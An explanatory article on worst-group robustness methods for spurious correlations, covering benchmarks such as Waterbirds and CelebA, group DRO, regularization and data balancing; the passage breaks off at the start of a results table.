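# Worst-group robustness methods for spurious correlations

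## What does worst-group accuracy measure, and why can average accuracy hide a failure?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers train it on labeled examples, adjusting its parameters until its answers match the labels, and they usually judge it by average accuracy, the share of new examples it gets right. Average accuracy can be high even when the classifier gets most examples of a rare kind wrong. Worst-group robustness methods are training procedures meant to raise accuracy on the kind of example a classifier handles worst. Most of the founding research, from about 2019 to 2023, concerns failures caused by spurious correlations, which are patterns that go with the label in the training data but have nothing to do with what the label means.

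*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) collects examples of spurious correlations from earlier work. In ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, most pictures labeled "butterfly" also contain flowers, and most pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding it. Neural networks trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. Such a network can do well on scans from the hospitals it was trained on and still be useless at other hospitals.

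The flowers and the metal tokens are spurious attributes, properties of the input that correlate with the label in the training data but do not determine it. The core features, here the butterfly and the state of the lungs, determine the label. A decision rule that relies on a spurious attribute is called a shortcut.

Standard training does not discourage shortcuts. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the parameters θ that minimize the average loss, (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), over the n training examples. The loss ℓ grows as the model's answer for input xᵢ gets further from the label yᵢ. Every example has equal weight, so a rule that works for 95% of them already achieves most of the possible reduction in average loss.

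### A worked case: Waterbirds

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the field's most used test case, an artificial dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, so the background is a spurious attribute by construction.

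A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups here. Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are the majority groups, where the background matches the bird. The other two are the minority groups, which together contain 240 of the 4,795 images.

Some papers swap the group names. The largest group is landbirds on land, but *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) lists it as waterbirds on water, as do Kirichenko and colleagues. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) puts waterbirds at 23% of the training images, which fits only Sagawa's naming.

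Liu and colleagues also report an ERM model's accuracy on each test group. Multiplying each accuracy by the number of training images in that group gives the number of images the model would get right in new data with the same group sizes as the training set.

| Group | Training images | ERM accuracy | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.3% | 3,473.5 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 73.3% | 134.9 |
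| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 72.6% | 40.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.3% | 1,017.9 |
| All | 4,795 | 97.3% | about 4,667 |

The model classifies 4,667 of 4,795 images correctly, an average accuracy of 97.3%, but it gets more than a quarter of the waterbirds on land wrong. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four group accuracies, is 72.6%.

This barely affects the average because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the data. Classifying all of them correctly would raise the average by about 0.3 points, and misclassifying all of them would lower it by less than one. Losing a single point of accuracy on landbirds on land lowers the average by 0.7 points. Anyone tuning a model for average accuracy would therefore reject a change that fixed the smallest group completely but lowered accuracy on the largest by one point. By the same arithmetic, the minority groups contain 5%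 of the images but account for half of all mistakes.

A classifier that used only the background would be right on every majority image and wrong on every minority image, so it would score 95.0% on average and 0% on its worst group. An average of 97.3% is therefore less impressive than it looks. Models with the same average can also differ in worst-group accuracy. The ERM model that Sagawa and colleagues trained until it fitted the training data also averaged 97.3%, but it reached only 60.0% on its worst group. The gap between the two ERM baselines is probably due to training settings.

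Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds depends mostly on how strongly the background correlates with the bird in training, more than on any inherent difficulty in recognizing waterbirds on land. Kirichenko and colleagues built versions of the dataset in which the background agreed with the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and trained the same kind of network on each with ERM. Worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively.

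### What the number guarantees

Average accuracy is Σ α_g · acc_g, where α_g is the share of group g in the data and acc_g is the accuracy on that group. Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of acc_g over all groups, so it does not depend on the shares. This matters because the mix of groups may change once people start using the model, which can change the average. The average can never fall below the worst-group accuracy, whatever the mix. On Waterbirds, an ERM model with these accuracies would score 85.4% on average if all four groups were equally common, and 72.6%, its worst-group accuracy, if every photograph showed a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues likewise define the training problem as minimizing the loss under the worst possible mixture of the groups, and show that this mixture always puts all its weight on a single group.

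If only the proportions of the groups change, average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy. This guarantee no longer holds if the examples within a group change, for instance because of a new camera or a new species. It also covers only the groups that someone has defined. A Waterbirds model that failed on birds in flight could still have high worst-group accuracy, because the dataset's groups are not based on posture.

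Small groups also make worst-group accuracy noisy. If the Waterbirds test set of 5,794 images had kept the training proportions, about 68 would show waterbirds on land, and chance alone would move the measured accuracy on that group by about five points either way. To avoid this, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test sets. When they report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their training shares, so a figure like 97.3% reflects the training mix rather than the test mix. Researchers can't create more examples of a rare group in natural data. On the face dataset CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 3.7 points for ERM's worst-group accuracy, against 0.2 for its average. Differences of two or three points between methods on that dataset are therefore weak evidence unless the runs have been repeated.

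A higher worst-group accuracy can also have a price elsewhere. A model that answers "waterbird" more readily will recover waterbirds on land and will call more landbirds waterbirds as well. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, a comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, found a trade-off of this kind between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision. (Precision is the share of a model's answers for a class that are correct.)

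### Three more benchmarks

Three other datasets often appear in the literature. The ERM figures in the table come from Liu and colleagues. The CivilComments counts come from Idrissi and colleagues, who merge that dataset's groups into four.

| Benchmark | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group | ERM accuracy, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the celebrity in the photograph blond? | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 95.6% / 47.2% |
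| MultiNLI | Does the second sentence follow from the first, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words (*nobody*, *no*, *never*, *nothing*) in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | 82.4% / 67.9% |
| CivilComments | Is an online comment toxic? | Mention of a demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments that mention no identity | 92.6% / 57.4% |

CelebA has the widest gap. About 24% of the women in the training photographs are blond, compared with 2% of the men, and an ERM model correctly classifies the hair color of fewer than half of the blond men. The word "minority" fits this dataset badly. Liu and colleagues count non-blond women as a minority group because their hair color goes against the correlation, but this group is the largest of the four, with 71,629 images, and ERM classifies 95.1% of those images correctly.

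The correlation in MultiNLI arose because crowd workers who were asked to write a contradiction often used a negation. Of the pairs with a negation word, 76% are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs contain such a word, so the shortcut alone cannot give a model high average accuracy. The worst group also need not be the smallest. ERM has its lowest accuracy, 67.9%, on neutral pairs with a negation word (1,992 training examples), but it reaches 80.4% on the slightly rarer entailments with a negation word.

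Researchers group the comments in CivilComments in two different ways. The original annotations record whether a comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. *WILDS* (2020), the collection of benchmarks that gave the dataset its standard form, scores a model on the worst subpopulation. The usual scheme combines each of the eight identities with each of the two labels, toxic and non-toxic, to make 16 groups. These groups overlap, so a toxic comment about Muslim women belongs to two of them, while a comment that mentions none of the identities belongs to no group. Splitting by label matters because 84% of the comments that mention an identity are not toxic. A model that never flagged anything would therefore look fairly accurate on a group defined by identity alone, but it would score zero on the toxic groups.

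Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which directly minimizes the loss of the worst group, requires each example to belong to exactly one group, but the 16 groups overlap. Liu and colleagues therefore train it on four merged groups, formed by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity, and score every method on the 16. The smallest merged group, toxic comments that mention no identity, is not among the 16. Merging also averages over identities with very different accuracies. For example, ERM catches 74.6% of toxic comments that mention Black people and 57.4% of those that mention Christians. Readers need to know which grouping was used to interpret a worst-group figure for CivilComments. The size of the training set also varies between papers. Yang and colleagues list 148,304 training comments under eight attributes, with 1,003 in the smallest group.

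Does a low score on any of these datasets prove that the model uses a shortcut? Not by itself. Yang and colleagues split the input x into core features c and attributes a, and use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of a label y as a product of three terms:

P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The ratio P(c | y) / P(c) carries the evidence from the core features and should hold anywhere. The ratio P(a | y, c) / P(a | c) exceeds one when an attribute occurs with a label more often than the core features explain, as water does with waterbirds. This is a spurious correlation. P(y) is the class's share of the training data, and it tilts the model toward common classes regardless of the attributes. In this analysis, Waterbirds and CelebA have both spurious correlations and class imbalance. MultiNLI has rare attribute values, and CivilComments has both rare attribute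 values and a rare class. Neither is marked as having a spurious correlation, although Sagawa and Liu treat both as examples of one.

The ERM model's errors on CivilComments seem to come from both class imbalance and a shortcut based on identity words. They fall mostly on toxic comments, which make up 11% of the training data. If the shortcut were the only cause, they would fall on harmless comments that mention an identity. But the model also classifies 96.3% of harmless comments about Christians correctly and only 74.6% of those about Black people, which does look like a shortcut. A method that corrects only the class imbalance can still achieve good worst-group accuracy.

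### Who has to know the groups

Measuring a model's worst-group accuracy requires group labels, which record the group each example belongs to. The makers of Waterbirds already had these labels because they chose every background, and a word search can produce them for MultiNLI. For CivilComments, people had to mark each comment with every identity it mentions. Liu and colleagues stress that labeling groups for a whole training set is often too expensive, so methods differ in how many group labels they need and at what stage.

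Where labels can enter depends on how researchers build a model. They split their data into a training set for fitting the parameters, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set held back for the final measurement. Comparing candidates on the validation set is called model selection, and researchers use it to decide, among other things, how to prevent overfitting. A model overfits when it fits the training examples so closely that it does markedly worse on new ones. Regularization is any method that limits how closely a model can fit, such as a penalty on large parameter values. Early stopping limits the fit by ending training before the model has matched every example.

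Full group information means having group labels for both the training and validation data. Group DRO needs these labels, as do methods that drop or reweight training examples so that every group counts equally.

Other methods need group labels only for the validation data. Just Train Twice, by Liu and colleagues, gives more weight to the training examples that a first model misclassified, and uses group labels only to choose its settings. On CelebA, this means labeling 19,867 validation images instead of 162,770 training images. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), by Kirichenko and colleagues, only partly fits this category. It uses no group labels for the original training set, but it fits the network's last layer on a small set of examples in which all groups are equally common, so group labels help to train the model as well as to choose it.

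Without group information, researchers must select models using only class labels. They can use average accuracy or a measure such as worst-class accuracy, which Yang and colleagues found surprisingly effective.

A method's name doesn't show whether it uses group labels. ERM ignores groups during training, but the ERM model that reaches 72.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was tuned for that metric on validation data, so it uses validation group labels. *WILDS* acknowledges that its own ERM baselines also use group labels this way, and calls the use implicit and very mild. Idrissi and colleagues say that every method in their comparison, including those that train without group labels, needs them in the validation set for model selection.

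Group information can also affect tuning without any group labels. In the Waterbirds validation set, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so even average accuracy gives the minority groups half the weight, compared with 5% in training. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the set this way to compare methods under stable settings. They warn that tuning would be harder and noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data, which is what most practitioners would have.

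## How does group DRO work, and why does it fail without strong regularization?

Group DRO trains on the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, which can hide high loss on small groups. Training uses the group labels, but the model does not take them as input because it has to work without them at test time. Earlier work had used the idea for changes in class frequencies and data sources. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural networks and found that with ordinary training settings it gave little or no improvement on two of their three datasets.

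### The objective

Write L_g(θ) for the average loss of model θ on the examples of group g. ERM minimizes Σ α_g L_g(θ), with α_g again the group's share of the data. Group DRO solves

min_θ max_g L_g(θ)

This objective follows from the worry that the mix of groups may change after training. If the new proportions are q₁, …, q_m, the loss is Σ q_g L_g(θ), and a cautious developer would minimize it under the worst possible proportions:

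min_θ max_q Σ q_g L_g(θ)

The two problems are the same because, for a fixed model, Σ q_g L_g is a weighted average of the group losses. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest member, and it equals that member when that member has all the weight. For example, if the losses on Waterbirds were a hypothetical 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.5 for landbirds on water, 1.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for waterbirds on water, an equal mixture would have a loss of 0.475. Shifting weight from any other group to waterbirds on land would raise the loss, up to 1.2 when that group had all the weight. If two groups tie for the worst, any mixture of them has the same loss as either group alone, so it is enough to check the groups one by one.

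General distributionally robust optimization (DRO) guards against every distribution within some distance of the training data, including implausible ones, so it can make a model too pessimistic. Group DRO uses predefined groups to narrow the set of distributions to shifts that there is reason to expect.

### The algorithm

The simplest procedure would find the worst group at every step and train on that group alone. An earlier group DRO algorithm picked the worst group in this way, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable under some settings. Theirs keeps a running weight q_g for each group and changes the weights gradually. It repeats these steps:

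1. Draw a group g uniformly at random, then draw an example (x, y) from that group.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η_q · ℓ(θ; x, y)), where the step size η_q sets how fast the weights move.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move the model: θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ(θ; x, y).

The weight update is exponentiated-gradient ascent. The derivative of Σ q_g L_g with respect to q_g is L_g, so a group with a high loss gains weight, and the exponential keeps every weight positive. The last step is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, except that the group's weight scales the gradient.

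The effect is easier to see when all the groups change at once, which is how Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the update. With equal starting weights, a step size of 1 and the losses above:

| Group | Loss | Old weight | Old weight × exp(loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.276 | 0.15 |
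| Landbirds on water | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.412 | 0.23 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.830 | 0.46 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.276 | 0.15 |

If the losses stayed the same for four more rounds, waterbirds on land would hold 96% of the weight, and training would be close to minimizing that group's loss alone. In practice, the gradient steps lower the loss on waterbirds on land, the loss on another group may rise, and the weights change accordingly.

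The real algorithm samples one group at a time, so only the sampled group's weight gets multiplied. If it had drawn a waterbird on land with a loss of 1.2, that group's weight would have risen from 0.25 to 0.53 and the other three would have dropped to 0.16 each. In their experiments, Sagawa and colleagues used small batches rather than single examples. Training time was within 5% of that of plain stochastic gradient descent, because computing the losses and gradients takes most of the time. The method has also been adapted for speech recognition, where *CTC-DRO* (2025) starts from the same objective and alternating updates to reduce performance differences between languages.

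### Why a perfect fit defeats the objective

Sagawa and colleagues trained the image network ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. Both start from pretrained weights and are overparameterized, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example.

If such a network reaches zero average training loss, every group's loss must also be zero, including the worst group's, because losses are never negative. A model that fits the training data perfectly is therefore optimal for both ERM and group DRO, and all perfect fits have the same value under either objective.

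In practice, training loss only gets close to zero, but the argument still holds. The average loss is at least α_g L_g for each group, so L_g is at most the average divided by α_g. The smallest Waterbirds group has 1.2% of the data, so its loss is at most about 86 times the average. If the average training loss is 0.0001, every group's loss is below 0.009, which leaves little for group DRO to reduce.

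Under standard settings, the ERM models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group of all three datasets, but their worst-group test accuracy was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%. The network had fit the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set without learning enough from them to recognize new ones reliably. Group DRO acts only on training loss, so it cannot control the generalization gap, which is the difference between a group's test loss and its training loss.

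This doesn't yet prove that ERM and group DRO produce the same model, because many different models fit the training data perfectly. Zhai and colleagues proved part of this, starting with linear models trained on squared loss. Each gradient step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. Reweighting the groups changes the coefficients in that sum but adds no new directions. When there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one set of parameters reachable this way fits every label. So if training reaches zero loss, it ends at those parameters regardless of the group weights, even if the weights change at every step, as they do in group DRO.

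Zhai and colleagues checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, with a linear model of 784 parameters. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters. They then extended the result to wide networks, where the gap between a reweighted model's predictions and an ERM model's shrinks to zero as the width grows.

Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO and ERM as performing alike under standard regularization, and their worst-group test accuracy was similar on CelebA (41.1% for both) and MultiNLI (66.4% for group DRO against 65.7% for ERM). On Waterbirds, however, group DRO reached 76.9% against 60.0% for ERM, although both had 100% training accuracy in every group. That gap is far larger than test-set noise. It does not contradict the zero-loss argument, which concerns the objective and not how training reaches a perfect fit. It also does not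 refute Zhai and colleagues, whose unregularized result for networks assumes squared loss, extreme width and very long training, while the Waterbirds experiment trained an ordinary network on a classification task. But it is a little too strong to say that group DRO does nothing without strong regularization, because it can give a gain, though not reliably.

### What regularization changes

Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the perfect fit that seemed to cause the failure. The first was to strengthen the ℓ₂ penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss. They raised λ from the usual ResNet50 setting of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was to stop training early. They trained ResNet50 for one pass through the data, instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and BERT for 3 passes instead of 20.

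Each cell below gives ERM first and group DRO second, in percent.

| Setting | Dataset | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 76.9 | 97.3 / 97.4 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 / 100.0 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 94.8 / 94.7 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 / 99.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 | 82.5 / 82.0 |
| Strong ℓ₂ penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 / 97.5 | 21.3 / 84.6 | 95.7 / 96.6 |
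| Strong ℓ₂ penalty | CelebA | 40.4 / 93.4 | 37.8 / 86.7 | 95.8 / 93.5 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 / 74.2 | 6.7 / 86.0 | 93.8 / 93.2 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 / 85.1 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 94.6 / 91.8 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 / 83.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 | 82.8 / 81.4 |

Regularization alone lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty cut it from 60.0% to 21.3%, and early stopping cut it to 6.7%. A regularized model that can no longer fit all the training data must make some errors, and errors on the smallest groups add the least to the average loss that ERM minimizes but the most to the group DRO objective.

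Group DRO and strong regularization work only in combination. Regularization brings each group's test accuracy close to its training accuracy, but it also prevents the model from fitting every training example. Group DRO then shifts those errors away from the worst group. On CelebA, group DRO with a strong penalty had a worst-group accuracy of 93.4% in training and 86.7% in testing, while the unregularized model's fell from 100% in training to 41.1% in testing.

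The type of regularization also matters. For BERT on MultiNLI, penalties between 0.01 and 10 either left worst-group accuracy unchanged or lowered it, and the whole gain came from early stopping.

Zhai and colleagues show that, for very wide networks trained on squared loss, regularization makes a real difference only if the penalty noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. If the training loss still gets below some small ε, the regularized model's predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by at most order √ε. In their six-image experiment, all three methods reached the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1 and different parameters with a penalty of 10. This matches the table, where every large gain on CelebA and MultiNLI goes with training accuracy well below 100%. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping, which their theorems exclude, lets such methods beat ERM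 on some easy tasks.

Even a well-regularized model can learn only a limited amount from a few dozen examples. The 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that group DRO is limited because the minority examples may be too few to represent their group, especially in complex data. In its comparison, group DRO generally corrected shortcuts more strongly than DFR, the last-layer method. On one version of a synthetic dataset of squares, group DRO raised minority accuracy from near zero to about 50%, but majority accuracy fell. On another version, it raised minority accuracy substantially and majority accuracy stayed high.

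### Adjusting for group size

Regularization narrows the generalization gap unevenly. In the Waterbirds model with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group fell by 15.4 points from training to test, and in the largest by only 1.0. Equal training losses would therefore still mean unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

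min_θ max_g { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g }

Here n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer tunes. The form comes from learning theory, where bounds on overfitting typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples.

On Waterbirds, C = 2 worked best on validation data. The added term is then 2/√56 ≈ 0.27 for waterbirds on land, 0.15 for landbirds on water, 0.06 for waterbirds on water and 0.03 for landbirds on land. The adjusted losses for waterbirds on land and landbirds on land are therefore equal only when the unadjusted loss for waterbirds on land is about 0.23 lower. The adjustment has no effect in ERM because it would add the same constant to every model's average loss.

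With the adjustment, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, eliminating more than a third of the errors in that group. Average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. At C = 4 the adjustment was too large and improved the small groups' accuracy at the expense of the large ones'. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only 1.1 points, from 86.7% to 87.8%. Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to the ℓ₂ penalty, which had already evened out the generalization gaps across groups. The adjustment is also small in a dataset of that size. With C = 2, it would add 0.05 to the loss for the 1,387 blond men.

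### Could fixed weights do the same job?

Group DRO sets group weights through a minimax game. A developer could instead use importance weighting, which fixes the weights in advance and minimizes Σ w_g α_g L_g(θ) for chosen constants w_g.

A function is convex when a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph, so any local minimum is also a global one. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex in the parameters, then under mild conditions on the set of models, the group DRO solution also minimizes the ordinary weighted loss for some mixture of the groups. Reweighting can therefore reach the group DRO solution in principle, but finding the right mixture is as hard as solving group DRO itself, so the usual choice of one over the group's size is a guess.

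When the loss is non-convex, there may be no fixed weights for which minimizing the weighted loss gives the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two data points and a single parameter, and simple numbers can illustrate the same effect. Suppose model A has loss 0 on the first point and 1 on the second, model B has the reverse, and a compromise model has loss 0.6 on both. Group DRO selects the compromise because its worst-case loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for A and B. The compromise also has a weighted loss of 0.6 under any weights, but the better of A and B always has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, because at least one point carries no more than half the weight. Minimizing the weighted loss therefore selects A or B, whatever the weights.

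In experiments on neural networks, Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO with a baseline that they call upweighting, although it works by drawing examples from each group equally often. They tried the same penalty strengths for all three methods and chose the stopping point with the best worst-group validation accuracy. For group DRO, they also tried several values of C, but only at one penalty strength. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets, followed by average accuracy.

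| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9); 97.0 | 88.0 (1.3); 95.1 | 91.4 (1.1); 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7); 94.9 | 83.3 (2.8); 92.9 | 88.9 (2.3); 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6); 82.8 | 64.8 (1.6); 81.2 | 77.7 (1.4); 81.4 |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling alone achieves most of the gain over ERM. Group DRO adds 3.4 points on Waterbirds, about two standard deviations of the difference, and 5.6 points on CelebA, less than two standard deviations. These standard deviations reflect the size of the test set, not the variation between training runs.

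On MultiNLI, by contrast, upweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, below ERM, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues think that upweighting fitted the rarest group at the expense of the others. That is plausible, since the rarest group in MultiNLI is not the one on which ERM does worst. Upweighting sets its weights by group size, so it favors the rarest group, whereas group DRO shifts weight toward the group with the highest loss.

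The ERM column is a weak baseline, though. On Waterbirds, group DRO beats it by 28 points but is only 19 points better than the ERM model of Liu and colleagues.

### What the convergence theory covers

Sagawa and colleagues also prove that their algorithm finds the solution it aims for, under conditions that no deep network meets. The loss has to be convex in the parameters, between 0 and B_ℓ, with gradients no larger than B_∇, and the parameters have to stay in a convex set within distance B_Θ of zero. After T steps, let ε_T be the error of the average of all the models visited so far, a quantity at least as large as the excess of that model's worst-group loss over the best possible one. Then

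E[ε_T] ≤ 2m √(10 (B_Θ² B_∇² + B_ℓ² log m) / T)

with m the number of groups. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. For ResNet50 and BERT, whose losses are not convex, Sagawa and colleagues offer only the observation that the algorithm behaved well.

The theorem also has no bearing on the failure described above, because it concerns the loss on the distribution the examples are drawn from. When one group's examples are drawn from 56 stored photographs, the bound applies only to the loss on those 56.

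Later theory has mostly tried to reduce the factor m. Sagawa's bound implies that the number of examples needed for an error of ε grows like m² log m / ε². Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, trace this to noise in the algorithm's gradients. If the algorithm draws groups uniformly, each group appears on average once in m steps, so an unbiased estimate has to multiply its loss by m, which magnifies the noise. They instead draw one example from every group at each step, or choose one group at a time with a bandit algorithm, which chooses among options while learning how good each one is. Either method reduces the requirement to m log m / ε². *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) proves that any algorithm needs at least on the order of m / ε² examples,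 so this is close to the best possible.

This matters little with four groups, but with a hundred, such as one for each hospital that shares a model, it could cut the data requirement about a hundredfold. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, go below even that limit for problems with extra structure. They assume that for any model, a set of at most β groups has losses above all the others by a margin λ. The part of the data requirement that grows fastest as the target error ε shrinks then depends on β instead of the total number of groups. Identifying the high-loss groups takes additional samples. In the simplest version of the algorithm, that number grows with the total number of groups and as 1/λ², so the saving appears when ε is small compared with λ.

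When there are many groups, a single group that the model cannot learn well can also dominate the maximum loss. If one hospital's labels are mostly wrong, group DRO will put most of the weight on that hospital and neglect the rest. Zhang and colleagues propose minimizing the average loss of the k worst groups, which reduces the effect of an outlier but weakens the guarantee for the very worst group.

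Work from 2025 and 2026 has tried to relax the convexity assumption. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) proves that a version of the alternating algorithm reaches a nearly stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero but the loss need not be at its minimum. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses an objective that also guards against small shifts within each group. It recovers the 1/√T rate, but only when the network's features are frozen and just the last layer is trained. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) covers a single neuron. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) treats group DRO as one example of a class of problems that satisfy a particular condition on the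 shape of the loss. None of these results guarantees that a fully trained deep network reaches the group DRO optimum, let alone that it generalizes.

### When the groups are wrong

Group DRO requires someone to choose the groups, but a test on CelebA suggests it can still help when they are chosen imperfectly. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones: eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face. Combined with hair color, these attributes make 64 groups. The model's worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it was trained with the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

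The proxy there was good. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) examined worse ones, starting from a real case in which a chest X-ray model diagnosed one sex more accurately than the other. Rebalancing the data by sex did not help, because the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as a shortcut, and these appeared in different proportions in men and women.

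They recreated this situation in four datasets (colored digits, chest X-rays, CelebA and CivilComments). A spurious attribute A agreed with the label Y in 87.5% of the training examples. A second attribute S, which split the data in half, had no direct link to the label, but A agreed with Y in 95% of one half and 80% of the other. A developer who inspected an ERM model on validation data would see a performance gap between the two halves and reasonably group the data by S.

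Grouping by S hurt performance on unbiased test data in 10 of 16 experiments across four mitigation methods, including group DRO and group-balanced sampling. Grouping by A and Y together, the standard choice in this literature, raised the AUC by more than 0.07 in some cases. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Groupings not based on this pairing of A and Y lowered the AUC by up to 0.08.

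Even the gap between the halves of S shrank more when S was left out of the grouping. ERM's accuracy on the worse half was 70.5%. The average for group DRO and balanced sampling was 69.4% with groups based on S and 77.9% with groups based on A and Y.

Reweighting can change how much each group counts, but not the mix of examples within it. Both halves of S consist mostly of examples in which the shortcut works, so no weighting of the two halves yields data in which A and Y are unrelated. Splitting by A and Y separates out the examples where the shortcut fails, so reweighting can make them count as much as the others. Alloula and colleagues calculated, for each grouping, how close reweighting could bring the training mix to the unbiased test mix. This distance predicted performance well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. The calculation is suited to controlled experiments rather than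 practical use, because it requires knowing the unbiased mix and every relevant attribute.

Smaller errors in the grouping do less harm. Splitting the right groups more finely made no significant difference. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which adapts group reweighting to a small language model that labels passages of text, found a similarly small difference between coarse and fine groupings. It also found a practical problem with reweighting whole training examples. When one example has several annotations from different groups, the easy and hard annotations get the same emphasis. Alloula and colleagues found that group DRO's performance began to drop when more than 10% of the group labels were wrong, but it still beat ERM. With completely random groups, it generally did worse than ERM. They advise against mitigation when a developer doesn't know whether the recorded attributes are related to the failure.

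## Can simple balancing of the data do as well?

Group DRO shifts weight between groups throughout training. A developer with the same group labels could instead balance the data before training with plain ERM. Idrissi and colleagues tested how much accuracy this simpler approach loses.

Idrissi and colleagues used four baselines, which balance either the classes or the groups by either subsampling or upsampling. Subsampling randomly discards examples once, before training, until every class or group is the size of the smallest one. Upsampling, which they call reweighting, keeps all the data but draws examples from small classes or groups more often, so that batches are balanced on average. They did not separately test upweighting, which multiplies the loss on small groups instead and has the same effect on average.

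On Waterbirds, group subsampling keeps 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 of 4,795. On CelebA, it keeps 5,548 of 162,770. Group upsampling discards nothing, but on Waterbirds it shows the network each image of a waterbird on land about 21 times per pass and a typical image of a landbird on land once every three passes.

Class balancing needs no group labels for the training data, and it can still help the worst group. Blond men in CelebA belong to the smaller class, so balancing blond against non-blond gives them more weight too.

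### The comparison

Idrissi and colleagues compared the four baselines with ERM, group DRO and Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that a first model got wrong. They tried 50 random hyperparameter combinations for each method on each dataset and ran each combination five times. They chose the best combination and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. Every method does much worse without those labels. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent.

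| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 39 |
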